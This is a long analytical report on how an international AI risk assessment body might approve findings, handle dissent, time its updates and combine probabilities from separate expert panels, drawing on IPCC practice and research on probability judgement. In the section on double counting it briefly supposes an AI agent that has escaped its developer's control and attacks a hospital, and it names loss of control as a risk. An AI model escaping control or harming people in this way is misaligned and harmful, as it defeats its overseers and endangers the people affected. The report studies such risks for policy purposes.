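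Under Morse and colleagues' plan, the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so even a majority of 26 could not delete an unwelcome finding. But the council would also have to approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds, so 14 states could stop publication. A group of states too small to amend a probability could therefore still threaten to reject the report that contains it.

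Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts who develop a consensus and the policymakers who represent national interests. They favor broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in the working groups. If legitimacy were the main concern, they say, governments might approve the commission's key documents line by line, as they do for the climate panel. They conclude that a commission with broad political representation may fail to build scientific consensus effectively, and that less formal advisory panels may be better suited to such a fast-moving technology.

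Pouget and colleagues propose dividing the work to address this tension. Governments and scientists would write the UN report together over several years, which would build political support. Independent academics would control the annual report on advanced AI, and governments might only endorse the scope of its questions. The possible hosts were the network of testing institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. But the institutes represent few countries, the OECD could not easily include China as an equal partner, and the council depends heavily on project funding.

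| Design | Who can change the experts' text | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel as created | Its members only | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Morse and colleagues | Council of states, by two-thirds | Yearly, with group reports every six months |
| Pouget and colleagues, UN report | Governments together with scientists | Every few years |
| Pouget and colleagues, separate report | Independent scientists only | At least yearly |
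| Ho and colleagues | Experts, or states line by line | Not fixed |
| Climate panel | Governments by consensus, for the summary | Every five to seven years |

The body that the General Assembly created resembles an option that Pouget and colleagues advised against. They warned that a purely scientific process within the UN could cover so many subjects that it would dilute the treatment of AI risk, and could still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The body's first report does cover a very wide range of subjects. But the *International AI Safety Report* has continued as a separate, narrower assessment, so there are now two processes, as Pouget and colleagues recommended, though neither closely involves governments.

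### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The IPCC's scientists write long technical reports and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Government delegates and the lead scientists then go through the summary together, one sentence at a time. Delegates can propose changes, but each change must be consistent with the technical report, and the scientists say whether it is. A sentence passes when no government still objects. With 195 member governments, the process is slow and tiring.

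In return, a government that has accepted every sentence of the summary can hardly dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. Pouget and colleagues say this political support helps the findings enter national and international policies directly. Delegates also learn the science by debating it.

*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts and found that review and approval generally made the text longer. But governments have also made some serious cuts. *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, 2014) describes how they removed material that sorted emissions by groups of countries. The material stayed in the technical report but was dropped from the summary, which ministers were most likely to read.

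Probabilities are especially vulnerable to compromise in such a meeting. Delegates who disagree about a sentence can often find vaguer words that both sides accept. If one side wants 3% and the other 10%, they can drop the number or settle on 6%, for which nobody has any evidence. Pouget and colleagues consider dilution a particular risk when a body assigns likelihoods to future scenarios, and they mention accusations that the IPCC made its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

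### The missing ice-sheet term

The best-known example of a consensus estimate leaving out a severe outcome is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that sea level would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range assumed that the ice of Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at roughly its 1993 to 2003 speed, because the authors thought the published research gave them no sound basis for estimating any future acceleration.

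The summary disclosed the omission. It said that the upper end of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that even larger values were possible, but the headline range did not include the extra amount. The previous report, from 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, but a coastal planner who looked only at the numbers might have concluded that the worst case had improved by 29 centimetres, when scientists had become less sure about the ice.

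In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues used this case to argue that seeking consensus draws attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. They accepted that consensus had helped establish the credibility of climate science, but thought that once it had, policymakers also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus can exclude or play down.

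Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, proposed a broader explanation. They collected cases in which climate assessments had predicted less change than occurred, and also examined Arctic ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation, so an alarming result has to meet a higher standard of proof than a reassuring one. If so, a group of scientists could understate a danger even without pressure from governments.

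The history of the ice-sheet omission supports that point. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) traces the decision through interviews with participants and IPCC documents. New observations had made the IPCC authors less certain about Antarctica, but the way the IPCC selected people and organised them into writing groups also made it harder for them to agree on a projection. Governments had not removed a number that the scientists wanted to publish. An AI assessment body could therefore omit a severe outcome in the same way, even if no government edited its text.

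The evidence for a general bias towards caution is weaker. Oppenheimer is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that some predictions were too high. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as greenhouse gases. They found no systematic tendency to predict too little or too much warming.

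*Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) found that a mid-1990s projection of about 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over 30 years came close to the 9 centimetres observed. But the projection was most cautious about the ice sheets, the least understood part of the system, and underestimated their contribution by about 2 centimetres. Errors elsewhere partly made up for this.

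Reports that need government approval can still mention extreme outcomes. In 2021 governments approved an IPCC summary in which scientists wrote that sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The scientists included this possibility alongside the likely range before they could agree on its probability.

### Broad consensus at the UN panel

Most of the worst AI risks are more like the ice sheets than global temperature, because there are few observations and experts disagree about the mechanism. Leaving out a disputed risk could therefore change a total considerably. Suppose a body agrees that the probability of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack within five years is 3%. Its members' estimates for an AI-assisted pandemic range from 0.1% to 10%, so they publish only the cyberattack figure. If the two events are independent, the probability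 of at least one is between 3.1% and 12.7%. A reader who takes 3% as the total is in effect assuming that the pandemic risk is zero.

The UN panel describes its first report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point, so one member cannot keep a finding out of the report. However, the panel does not say how broad the consensus has to be. Readers cannot tell whether 39 members support a sentence or only 25, or whether the others thought it too alarming or too mild.

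Tech Policy Press objects that the report smooths over disagreement, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The report does say that economic forecasts diverge, and it lists questions that science cannot yet answer. But it presents these as divisions in the literature and does not say how the panel's 40 members divide.

There is still a good case for broad consensus. Oweke argues that governments grant legitimacy to bodies they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national contexts, and that findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if scientists are completely isolated from governments. The UN panel has no state council, so its legitimacy depends on its membership. A report that experts from the United States, China, Russia and dozens of smaller countries broadly accept is harder to dismiss as one bloc's opinion.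 If the members had published 40 separate opinions, each government could have quoted the one it liked best. Requiring unanimity would have given every member a veto, and the panel had less than four months.

A panel could also approve findings by majority vote. The EU's scientific panel must adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority, and those rules must cover voting, according to the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). The rules can include a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Voting is quick and makes clear when a text has passed, but a bare majority could remove from the text a severe outcome that a large minority takes seriously.

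How dissent is handled therefore matters as much as the size of the majority. Morse and colleagues would let any state add a dissenting footnote. Advisory councils for industry and for civil society could also add footnotes if their members were unanimous. The expert committee and the working groups would be expected to include all credible positions, though someone would have to decide which ones are credible. Including them should make consensus easier because nobody would have to abandon a view in order to sign.

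The rules of the *International AI Safety Report* also let members of its advisory panel have dissenting views noted, according to the UK government. When the interim edition came out in 2024, the Irish representative used this right to say that its tone was "excessively negative". Readers cannot tell from this remark which risk the representative disagreed about or by how much. A dissent would be more useful if it gave a probability and a reason.

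If members disagree about a numerical estimate, they could agree to report the range of their views. They might write that 31 members put the probability of a defined harm below 5% and nine put it above 20%, and give the main reasons on each side. All 40 could approve that statement because it describes what each group believes. It would also show readers the higher estimates, which a vote or a compromise figure of 8% would hide. Members might want to give their numbers anonymously, particularly if they come from countries where contradicting the government is dangerous.

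### Approval takes time

Pouget and colleagues say the IPCC's process takes five to seven years, and Oweke says the biodiversity body's takes about three. Much of that time goes into reviewing drafts, which catches mistakes. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels provide.

Findings about AI could become outdated while they wait for approval. According to a study cited in the UN report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, or growing three- to eightfold in a year. The council of states that Morse and colleagues propose would meet three times a year, so a finished report might wait four months for approval, during which the length of those tasks could grow by about half or even double. The delay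 matters less for slower-moving subjects, such as how laws work, but an integrated estimate needs both kinds of evidence and is out of date if any important input is.

Morse and colleagues would reduce the problem by letting working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as the groups approve them. The final versions would follow after consultation with the expert committee. Governments would get the findings quickly and an official text later. But journalists would report the preliminary number first, and a later correction might get little attention.

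Governments could also save time by giving their approval at the start. They could agree on the harm, the date and the policy assumptions before the experts begin work, then receive the estimate without voting on it. Governments would still influence which dangers the experts examine, but they could no longer bargain over a probability after seeing it, and the experts could revise it without another approval meeting.

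### Updating by the calendar or after an event

The UN panel combines both methods by issuing thematic briefs, such as the one on the break-in at Hugging Face, between its annual reports. Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. In Morse and colleagues' plan, the council or the expert committee could ask for a special report, but the working group's chair would decide whether to write one.

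With a fixed calendar, governments know when to expect the findings, and nobody can accuse the experts of timing them to influence a vote. Findings from different years are also easier to compare. The Global Observatory's article recommends a method that the panel can repeat from year to year, because otherwise it will be hard to tell whether policies are reducing the risk. The weakness of a fixed calendar is that if a major event happens a week after publication, the panel may not assess it for almost a year.

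Updating only after events can distort a probability, because quiet periods are evidence too. Suppose experts think it equally likely that serious incidents occur in 10% of quarters or in 30%. After a quarter with an incident, the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 75%, and each quiet quarter should lower it. At the end of a year with one incident and three quiet quarters, it should be about 59%, but a body that revised its estimate only after the incident would still report 75%.

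When an incident prompts a new brief, the body should also count the time that passed without incidents, and it should revise the estimate on schedule even if nothing has happened. It should also decide in advance which events will trigger a new estimate. For example, it might promise one within eight weeks if a developer announces that a model has crossed its highest danger threshold, if an AI-assisted attack causes damage above a stated amount, or if a law that the estimate assumed is repealed. Without such a list, members could avoid an awkward subject by deciding it was not pressing enough, or rush out a brief because an incident had made headlines.

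Triggered updates also cause a problem when several panels contribute to the same estimate. If the capability panel revises its figures in October after a new model appears, and the governance panel's figures date from May, the joint probability combines October figures on capability with May expectations about regulation, even though the new model may change what governments do. Each shared variable would therefore need a date, and when one changed substantially, the other panels would have to reconsider the figures that depend on it.

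## How separate panels affect a combined probability

Panels that revise their figures on different dates make a joint probability harder to calculate. A more sweeping claim is that dividing the work among panels rules out a joint probability altogether. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An integrated estimate of a serious harm is the joint probability of several events.
2. These events depend on each other.
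3. Nobody can calculate the joint probability of dependent events from their marginal probabilities alone.
4. A panel can give only the marginal probabilities of events in its own subject.

If all of this is true, a body divided into subject panels cannot produce an integrated estimate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Few people would dispute that serious harms usually need several things to go wrong together. There is also good reason to think these things depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with capabilities useful for creating malware is likely to have capabilities useful for evading detection too, because capabilities tend to improve together. The remaining questions are how little we can learn about the combined probability from the marginal probabilities, and whether panels really have nothing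 else to offer.

### Four panels and one attack

The numbers in the following example are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Four panels each estimate the probability of one condition for a major AI-assisted cyberattack by the end of 2030:

- The capability panel gives a 50% probability that some AI system could greatly help with such an attack.
- The economics panel gives a 60% probability that the public can use the most capable systems without vetting.
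- The misuse panel gives a 20% probability that a competent group makes a serious attempt.
- The governance panel gives a 30% probability that the safeguards in place are too weak to stop a serious attempt.

Suppose the attack succeeds if all four conditions hold and fails otherwise. If the conditions were independent, an editor could multiply their probabilities to get 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

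But companies may tend to release their most capable systems because those earn the most, so the probability of wide access might be 80% if the capability exists. Criminals prefer tools that work and that they can get, so the probability of a serious attempt might be 40% if the capability exists and access is wide. If the safeguards were designed when attackers were weaker, the probability that they fail might be 60% when the other three conditions hold. The joint probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, or 9.6%, which is more than five times higher.

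No panel has made a mistake, and every marginal probability is the same as before. The governance panel's 30% is an average over all possible futures. The other three conditions hold together in 16% of those futures, and within that group the safeguards are too weak in 60% of cases. In the remaining 84% of futures, the safeguards are too weak in about 24% of cases, which brings the average to 30%. The panel would have no reason to work out the 60% unless someone asked about the futures where the other three conditions hold.

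Dependence can also make the attack less likely. An alarming capability might lead governments to restrict access, so the probability of wide access is only 40% if the capability exists. Defenders might also get the system first and use it to repair their networks. Under these assumptions, the joint probability could be as low as 0.4%, even though the four marginals are the same.

| Condition | Marginal | Given the conditions above it, if they reinforce each other | Given the conditions above it, if governments and defenders react well |
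|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wide access | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Serious attempt | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| All four | 1.8% if independent | 9.6% | 0.4% |

### The Fréchet bounds

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived limits on how far a joint probability can vary for given marginals. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

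> max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n events happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper limit in the example is 0.2, the probability of a serious attempt, because the four events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. The four marginals add up to 1.6, and subtracting 3 gives −1.4, so the lower limit is 0. The marginals alone therefore allow any combined probability from 0 to 20%. It would be 20% if every serious attempt happened in a future where the capability exists, access is wide and safeguards are weak, and 0 if, for example, serious attempts only ever happened when safeguards were strong.

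This range could still be useful to a government. If the misuse panel had put the probability of a serious attempt at 0.1%, the joint probability could not be higher than 0.1%, whatever the other panels estimated. The lower limit becomes useful when every event is likely. Four marginals of 95% guarantee a joint probability of at least 80%, which would help someone assess whether four safeguards would all work. Catastrophes usually need at least one unlikely event, so their marginals tend to give a useful upper limit but a lower limit of zero.

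How much separate panels weaken the combined estimate also depends on how the body divides the work. Suppose each panel covers one whole harm, and the panels on cyberattacks, pandemics and loss of control report probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%. The probability that at least one of these happens must lie between 3%, the largest figure, and 6%, the sum, which is a narrow range for an AI risk estimate. Separate panels are a much bigger problem when each covers one stage of the same harm, as in the four-panel example. The UN panel's seven domains mix the two approaches. Giving each panel a whole harm would make the total easier to calculate, but every panel would then need its own experts on capability, economics and governance.

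### Mismatched definitions and dates

The Fréchet bounds apply only if all the panels define the events in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, shows how easily a definition can change. After a pilot, the researchers raised the smallest financial loss that counted as catastrophic from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would therefore be catastrophic by the Californian definition, but neither catastrophic nor "severe" in the survey, where the severe category ended at $10 billion.

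Even panels that study the same danger can frame it differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares reports on biological misuse from the US National Academies of Sciences and RAND, an American research organisation. Unlike the National Academies, RAND mainly evaluated what the latest language models could do, and it warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. *Beyond the Binary* notes that such differences can lead to different policies, with one framing favouring continued monitoring and the other more active prevention. These differences would also make it hard to use a number from one report in a calculation based on the other.

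Mismatched time periods can distort a combined probability as much as mismatched definitions. In the four-panel example, the misuse panel's 20% covers the whole period to the end of 2030. If the panel had meant 20% a year, the probability of at least one serious attempt in five years would be about 67%, assuming the same risk each year and no dependence between years. The upper bound on the joint probability would then rise from 20% to 30%, because weak safeguards would become the least likely condition. An editor who mistook the annual figure for a five-year one would therefore get both the bounds and the estimate wrong.

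### Common causes and double counting

Two events can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the probability of a dangerous capability is 90% and the probability of a serious attempt to misuse it is 35%. If it is slow, the probabilities are 10% and 5%. Within each case the two events are independent. The overall probabilities are then 50% for the capability and 20% for the attempt. Even if the capability panel and the misuse panel each estimated their own figure correctly, multiplying the two would give 10%, while the true probability of both events is 16%.

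Weak governance can also be a common cause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists capacities that help control misuse, including incident reporting and continuous monitoring, and notes that one capacity may help with risks in several areas. Poor incident reporting may therefore make a number of harms more likely at the same time. Panels that study those harms separately would not show how likely a government is to face several at once.

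An editor can also count the same factor twice. Suppose the misuse panel estimates a 20% chance of a serious attempt. It believes nobody will make one unless the capability exists, and its estimate already includes the 50% chance that the capability won't exist. The probability of both the capability and an attempt is then 20%. An editor who multiplies this by the capability panel's 50% gets 10%, which is too low because the editor has discounted twice for the chance that the capability won't exist.

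When an editor adds up the probabilities of several harms, events counted by more than one panel inflate the total. For example, a cyber panel and a loss-of-control panel could both count an attack on a hospital by an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that some of its 24 risks overlap or interact, so adding up their separate probabilities would be a mistake.

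### Harms that no panel owns

Some harms may fall outside every panel's scope. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an evaluation can fail if testers assess components separately when the important behaviour emerges from their combination. An assessment body with separate panels could fail in the same way. A capability panel might find a purchasing agent harmless on its own, and an economics panel might estimate how many companies will use one. Neither would necessarily study what happens when thousands of these agents negotiate with each other. The United Nations report mentions that interactions between agents may create new risks, but says it does not aim to cover every possible risk.

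Jackson and colleagues correctly note that if the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger, the published probability may systematically underestimate the total and is closer to a lower bound. A lower bound can still help a government compare policies, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe because the missing scenarios might contain most of the risk.

### Feedback between subjects

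Investment raises capability, and better capability attracts more investment, so the economics and capability panels each need the other's forecast to make their own. Warnings can also change the risks they describe. If a body announces a 9.6% probability of a major cyberattack, governments may restrict access to the most capable systems, which lowers the probability. The forecast might then look wrong because governments acted on it.

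Most risk models leave out such loops. According to Jackson and colleagues, they usually model one attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, although defenders adapt and attackers change their tactics. One way to remove the loops is to give every variable a date. Capability in 2027 can then affect investment in 2028, which can affect capability in 2029, and the panels can work through the years in order.

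The drawback is that there are many more possible connections. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might depend on each other, and a model with ten has 45. If the four conditions in the example each had a separate value for each of five years, there would be 20 variables and 190 pairs. No set of panels could discuss every pair, so someone would have to judge which ones matter.

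### Asking panels conditional questions

Feedback, common causes and dependence all make the marginals insufficient, but a panel can give more than marginals. In the four-panel example, the body could have asked its governance experts:

> Suppose that by the end of 2030 an AI system exists that could greatly help with a major cyberattack, that anyone can use it without vetting, and that a competent group makes a serious attempt with it. What is the probability that the safeguards then in place are too weak to stop the attack?

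A panel can give conditional probabilities for events in its own subject, not only marginal ones, because it doesn't need to know how likely the conditions are. For example, an engineer can estimate whether a bridge would survive a flood without being able to forecast rain.

Four questions of this kind would be enough for the example. The capability panel would give an unconditional probability of 50%, and the other panels would give 80%, 40% and 60%, each assuming that the previous conditions were met. The panels would supply four numbers either way, so most of the extra work would be agreeing on the questions. Covering other routes to the same harm, such as attacks with stolen or restricted systems, would require more questions. Three conditions that can each be true or false have eight combinations, and the body would need answers for several of them.

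If there is time for only one conditional question, a question about the rarest condition is more useful, because that condition's probability sets the upper limit on the joint probability. Here the rarest condition is a serious attempt, at 20%. Learning that the probability of wide access is 80% when the capability exists would leave the range for the joint probability at 0 to 20%. Learning that safeguards would be too weak in 60% of the futures with a serious attempt would lower the upper limit to 12%.

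Whoever writes these questions needs to know, or at least suspect, that the strength of safeguards depends on the capability of the attacker's system. They also have to identify the shared variables, meaning the quantities that one panel estimates and another needs as an input, and define them identically for both. The generalist drafters in the plan by Morse and colleagues could do this, but they would have to start before the panels made their estimates. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence each other, can help organise the questions, although someone still has to decide which influences to draw.

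There is little established practice to copy. Ziosi and colleagues find limited guidance on how the results of model evaluations should feed into broader models of risk. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers often describe scenarios and estimate probabilities in two separate projects, so the estimates reflect the data they have and the scenarios have no usable probabilities. This problem can arise within a single team.

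The experts may also give poor estimates. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both their own field and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare. A specialist in hospital networks may struggle to imagine an attacker using an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Even if the question is worded carefully enough to tell her what to assume, she has no experience of defending against such a system.

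### The case for keeping panels separate

One large group could discuss every dependence as it came up, but it would lose some of the advantages of specialists. A group that had to settle questions about cyberattacks, labour markets and law would spend much of its time explaining the basics to its members. The loudest or most senior people might decide matters outside their field.

Separate parts are also easier to review. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers could check components of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For example, some studies measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge with access to an AI model. Reviewers could use the results to confirm or correct a misuse panel's estimate of how much AI helps beginners, even though no experiment can test the probability of a catastrophe. They would have much less to check if a single group produced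 one overall figure without showing its steps.

Keeping the panels apart may also stop one group's error from spreading. According to *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), when an estimate is split up, an error in one part may compensate for an error in another. If one panel's figure is 20% too high and another's is 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low. But if both are 20% too high, the product is 44% too high, and four such errors would more than double it. The benefit therefore depends on the panels making different mistakes. Four panels that all rely on the same exaggerated forecast of AI progress will share its error, and their separate signatures will make the result look better supported than it is.

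### When splitting a question improves the answer

MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately when they break it into parts. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them about ten quantities from almanacs and fact books. Some participants guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then multiplied. For the number of car accidents a year in the United States, the direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and the estimates calculated from components by a factor of 1.9.

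Splitting helped with five of the six very large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical improvement as roughly twentyfold, but they subtracted one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives about fourfold, which is still large. With smaller quantities, splitting often made estimates worse. Direct estimates of how many Argentines emigrate to the United States each year were wrong by a factor of about 5, while split estimates were wrong by a factor of 47.

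MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps when a quantity is extreme and very uncertain, and when its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The probability of an AI catastrophe certainly meets the first condition. It may not meet the second, because the chance that the public will have unvetted access to a particular kind of system in 2030 is also hard to estimate. A body could check this by asking its experts to estimate both the whole and the parts, then comparing how widely their answers vary. This is close to the procedure MacGregor and Armstrong recommend.

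The experiment is only indirect evidence about panels, because each participant estimated all the parts of a problem and the quantities were facts that someone could look up. MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with very small numbers too, but they tested only large ones. Participants were also badly overconfident with either method. Those who split the problem expected 33% of their answers to be within a tenth of the true value, but only 9% were.

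### How the split changes the answer

The way a body divides a question can change the probability estimates it receives. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the specific ways an event could happen usually raises its judged probability, even though the event is the same.

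An experiment on doctors comes remarkably close to a test of separate panels. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians the history of a 67-year-old man who had suffered a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
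| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The man could have only one of the four outcomes, so the total should have been 100%, and 164% was obviously wrong. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, but they still gave too much weight to the one in front of them. Panels that each study one danger could make the same mistake. It would be harder to spot, because several AI harms can all happen and their probabilities therefore have no fixed total.

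Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students to estimate the probability that a patient would survive in hospital and another the probability that the patient would die there. With only these two outcomes, the groups' average estimates added up to 99%. This suggests that totals differ from 100% mainly when people leave some alternatives vague. An editor can't correct the totals by scaling every estimate down, because Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in their experiments for *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

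The doctors also underestimated the probability of diagnoses that were not named. In another test, 59 hospital physicians estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them were given two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and they assigned an average of 50% to "none of the above". The other half were given three more named diagnoses, and they assigned 69% to those three and "none of the above" combined. A body that asks about a list of harms and "everything else" will therefore probably give too little weight to the harms that no panel covers.

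A related bias, partition dependence, comes from the number of possibilities people see in a question. Someone who knows little may begin by giving each possibility an equal probability. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, gives the example of next week's weather. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, such a person may see two possibilities and start at one half. If the question is which day will be hottest, they may see seven possibilities and start at one seventh for Sunday, although Sunday's chance of being hottest is the same.

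The bias can affect people who have some information. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged the applicant's chance of success. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more. Later research, including work by Fox and Clemen in 2005, examined how expertise and confidence influence the bias. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the effect on judgements, though it was weaker, but did not find consistent support for an effect on decisions.

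*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgement as a combination of the evidence and a prior belief about the possibilities. Suppose an expert's evidence supports a 4% probability of catastrophe, but she gives equal weight to that evidence and to a prior that divides probability evenly among the outcomes listed on a form. If the form lists only catastrophe and no catastrophe, she would give catastrophe 27%. If it lists no harm, minor harm, serious harm and catastrophe, she would give catastrophe 14.5%. Real experts would probably rely more on their evidence, but two panels could still disagree just because their forms listed different numbers of outcomes.

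Panels should therefore use the same categories for any quantity they share. A body could also ask both halves of each panel the same question, but divide the possible answers into different categories for each half. If the estimates differed a lot between the halves, the experts would probably know less than one would assume from their estimates.

### Which form of the claim holds

Separate panels that report only marginal probabilities cannot produce an integrated estimate of a harm that cuts across their subjects. If they use the same definitions and dates, they can set an upper limit on its probability, but for the rare events that matter most, they can seldom rule out a probability of zero. Better experts would not change this, because the missing information is how the subjects depend on each other.

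Separate panels can supply everything needed to calculate a combined probability if they answer conditional questions about agreed variables, although their answers may be rough and the list of questions incomplete. A body that wants to keep its specialists apart therefore needs someone with the authority to decide what each panel must ask the others, and to send out those questions before the panels settle their own figures.

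## How climate assessment links its working groups

The IPCC, the climate assessment body, has worked in separate groups for more than three decades. It connects them mainly by having every group use the same scenarios, which are descriptions of how events might unfold that other estimates depend on. The IPCC can then give the probability of a certain amount of warming if emissions follow a particular path. It gives no probability for the path itself, and climate researchers have argued about this omission since at least 2001.

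### From emissions to coral reefs

The IPCC's Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change. Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mainly means reducing emissions. In a statement of May 2026, the IPCC stressed that it does no research and runs no models. It assesses published work, currently about 50,000 papers and studies a year. Much of the linking between the groups' subjects therefore happens outside the IPCC, among the researchers whose work each group assesses.

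The chain for carbon dioxide (CO2), for example, begins with researchers who model energy and the economy, the field of Working Group III. They write emissions scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven for the next round of climate modelling. In the "Medium" scenario, governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025. The energy modellers pass on yearly figures for emissions and land use up to 2100.

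Climate modellers, whose work Working Group I assesses, use those emissions to calculate the concentration of CO2 in the air and the resulting warming. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) gives a preliminary median estimate for the Medium scenario of 2.8 °C of warming above preindustrial levels by 2100. The 5% to 95% range is 2.1 to 3.7 °C, and the chance of reaching 4 °C is about 2%. These figures come from 841 runs of a simple climate model, which differ in how strongly the climate responds and how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb.

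Impact researchers then estimate the damage that the warming would cause. A 2018 IPCC special report projected that more than 99% of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at 2 °C. Under the Medium scenario, warming passes 2 °C in over 95% of the runs, so nearly all these reefs would almost certainly be lost if policies stayed as they were in 2025. An earlier study cited by the IPCC (2007) followed the same steps. It found that stabilising CO2 at 450, 550 or 650 parts per million would not prevent widespread reef bleaching by 2100.

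The quantity changes from tonnes of emissions to degrees of warming to the share of reefs lost, and at each step the next group needs only a few figures from the one before. Global temperature is the most useful shared variable, because an impact researcher can study a world that is 2 °C warmer without knowing how it got there. Information also flows back to the start of the chain. For the IPCC's sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, researchers tuned simple climate models to match the large ones, and Working Group III used the simple models to sort hundreds of emissions scenarios by the warming they would cause.

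### What the other links join and leave apart

Damage depends on more than temperature, so the scenarios also include population and income. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares two scenarios that trap about the same amount of extra heat by 2100, one with a large population whose incomes grow slowly and the other with a small, rich population. Coral would fare equally badly in both, but the richer population could afford more sea walls and air conditioning. Impact researchers who took only the temperature from each scenario would miss this difference.

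Van Vuuren and colleagues state that all seven scenarios assume no climate impacts, because other researchers will work out the impacts afterwards. The assumption matters most in the scenario with the highest emissions, where failed harvests and flooded ports do not slow the economic growth that causes the emissions. It lets results pass from one group to the next without feeding back into the scenarios, but it makes the hottest futures less believable.

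Integrated assessment models calculate energy use, land use and emissions together from assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. This prevents a scenario from, for example, using the same land for both forests and biofuel. Some also include a simple climate model and an estimate of the cost of climate damage. But they represent the climate far more crudely than large physical models do, so researchers still need those for questions about regional rainfall or heatwaves.

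The "reasons for concern" diagrams connect warming to risk. Each of the five columns represents one kind of worry, such as the loss of unique ecosystems or an unfair distribution of harm, and its colour deepens as the temperature rises. Experts choose the colours by judgement. The diagrams don't depend on any scenario, so they stay useful when the scenarios change. A reader needs more than one group's findings to judge the danger. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the highest emissions scenario has come down, while Working Group II has raised its assessment of the risk at a given temperature for all five reasons. Someone who knew only the first finding might conclude that the danger had shrunk. The colours are not probabilities, however, so they can't be multiplied by the probability of a given level of warming, such as a 2% chance of 4 °C.

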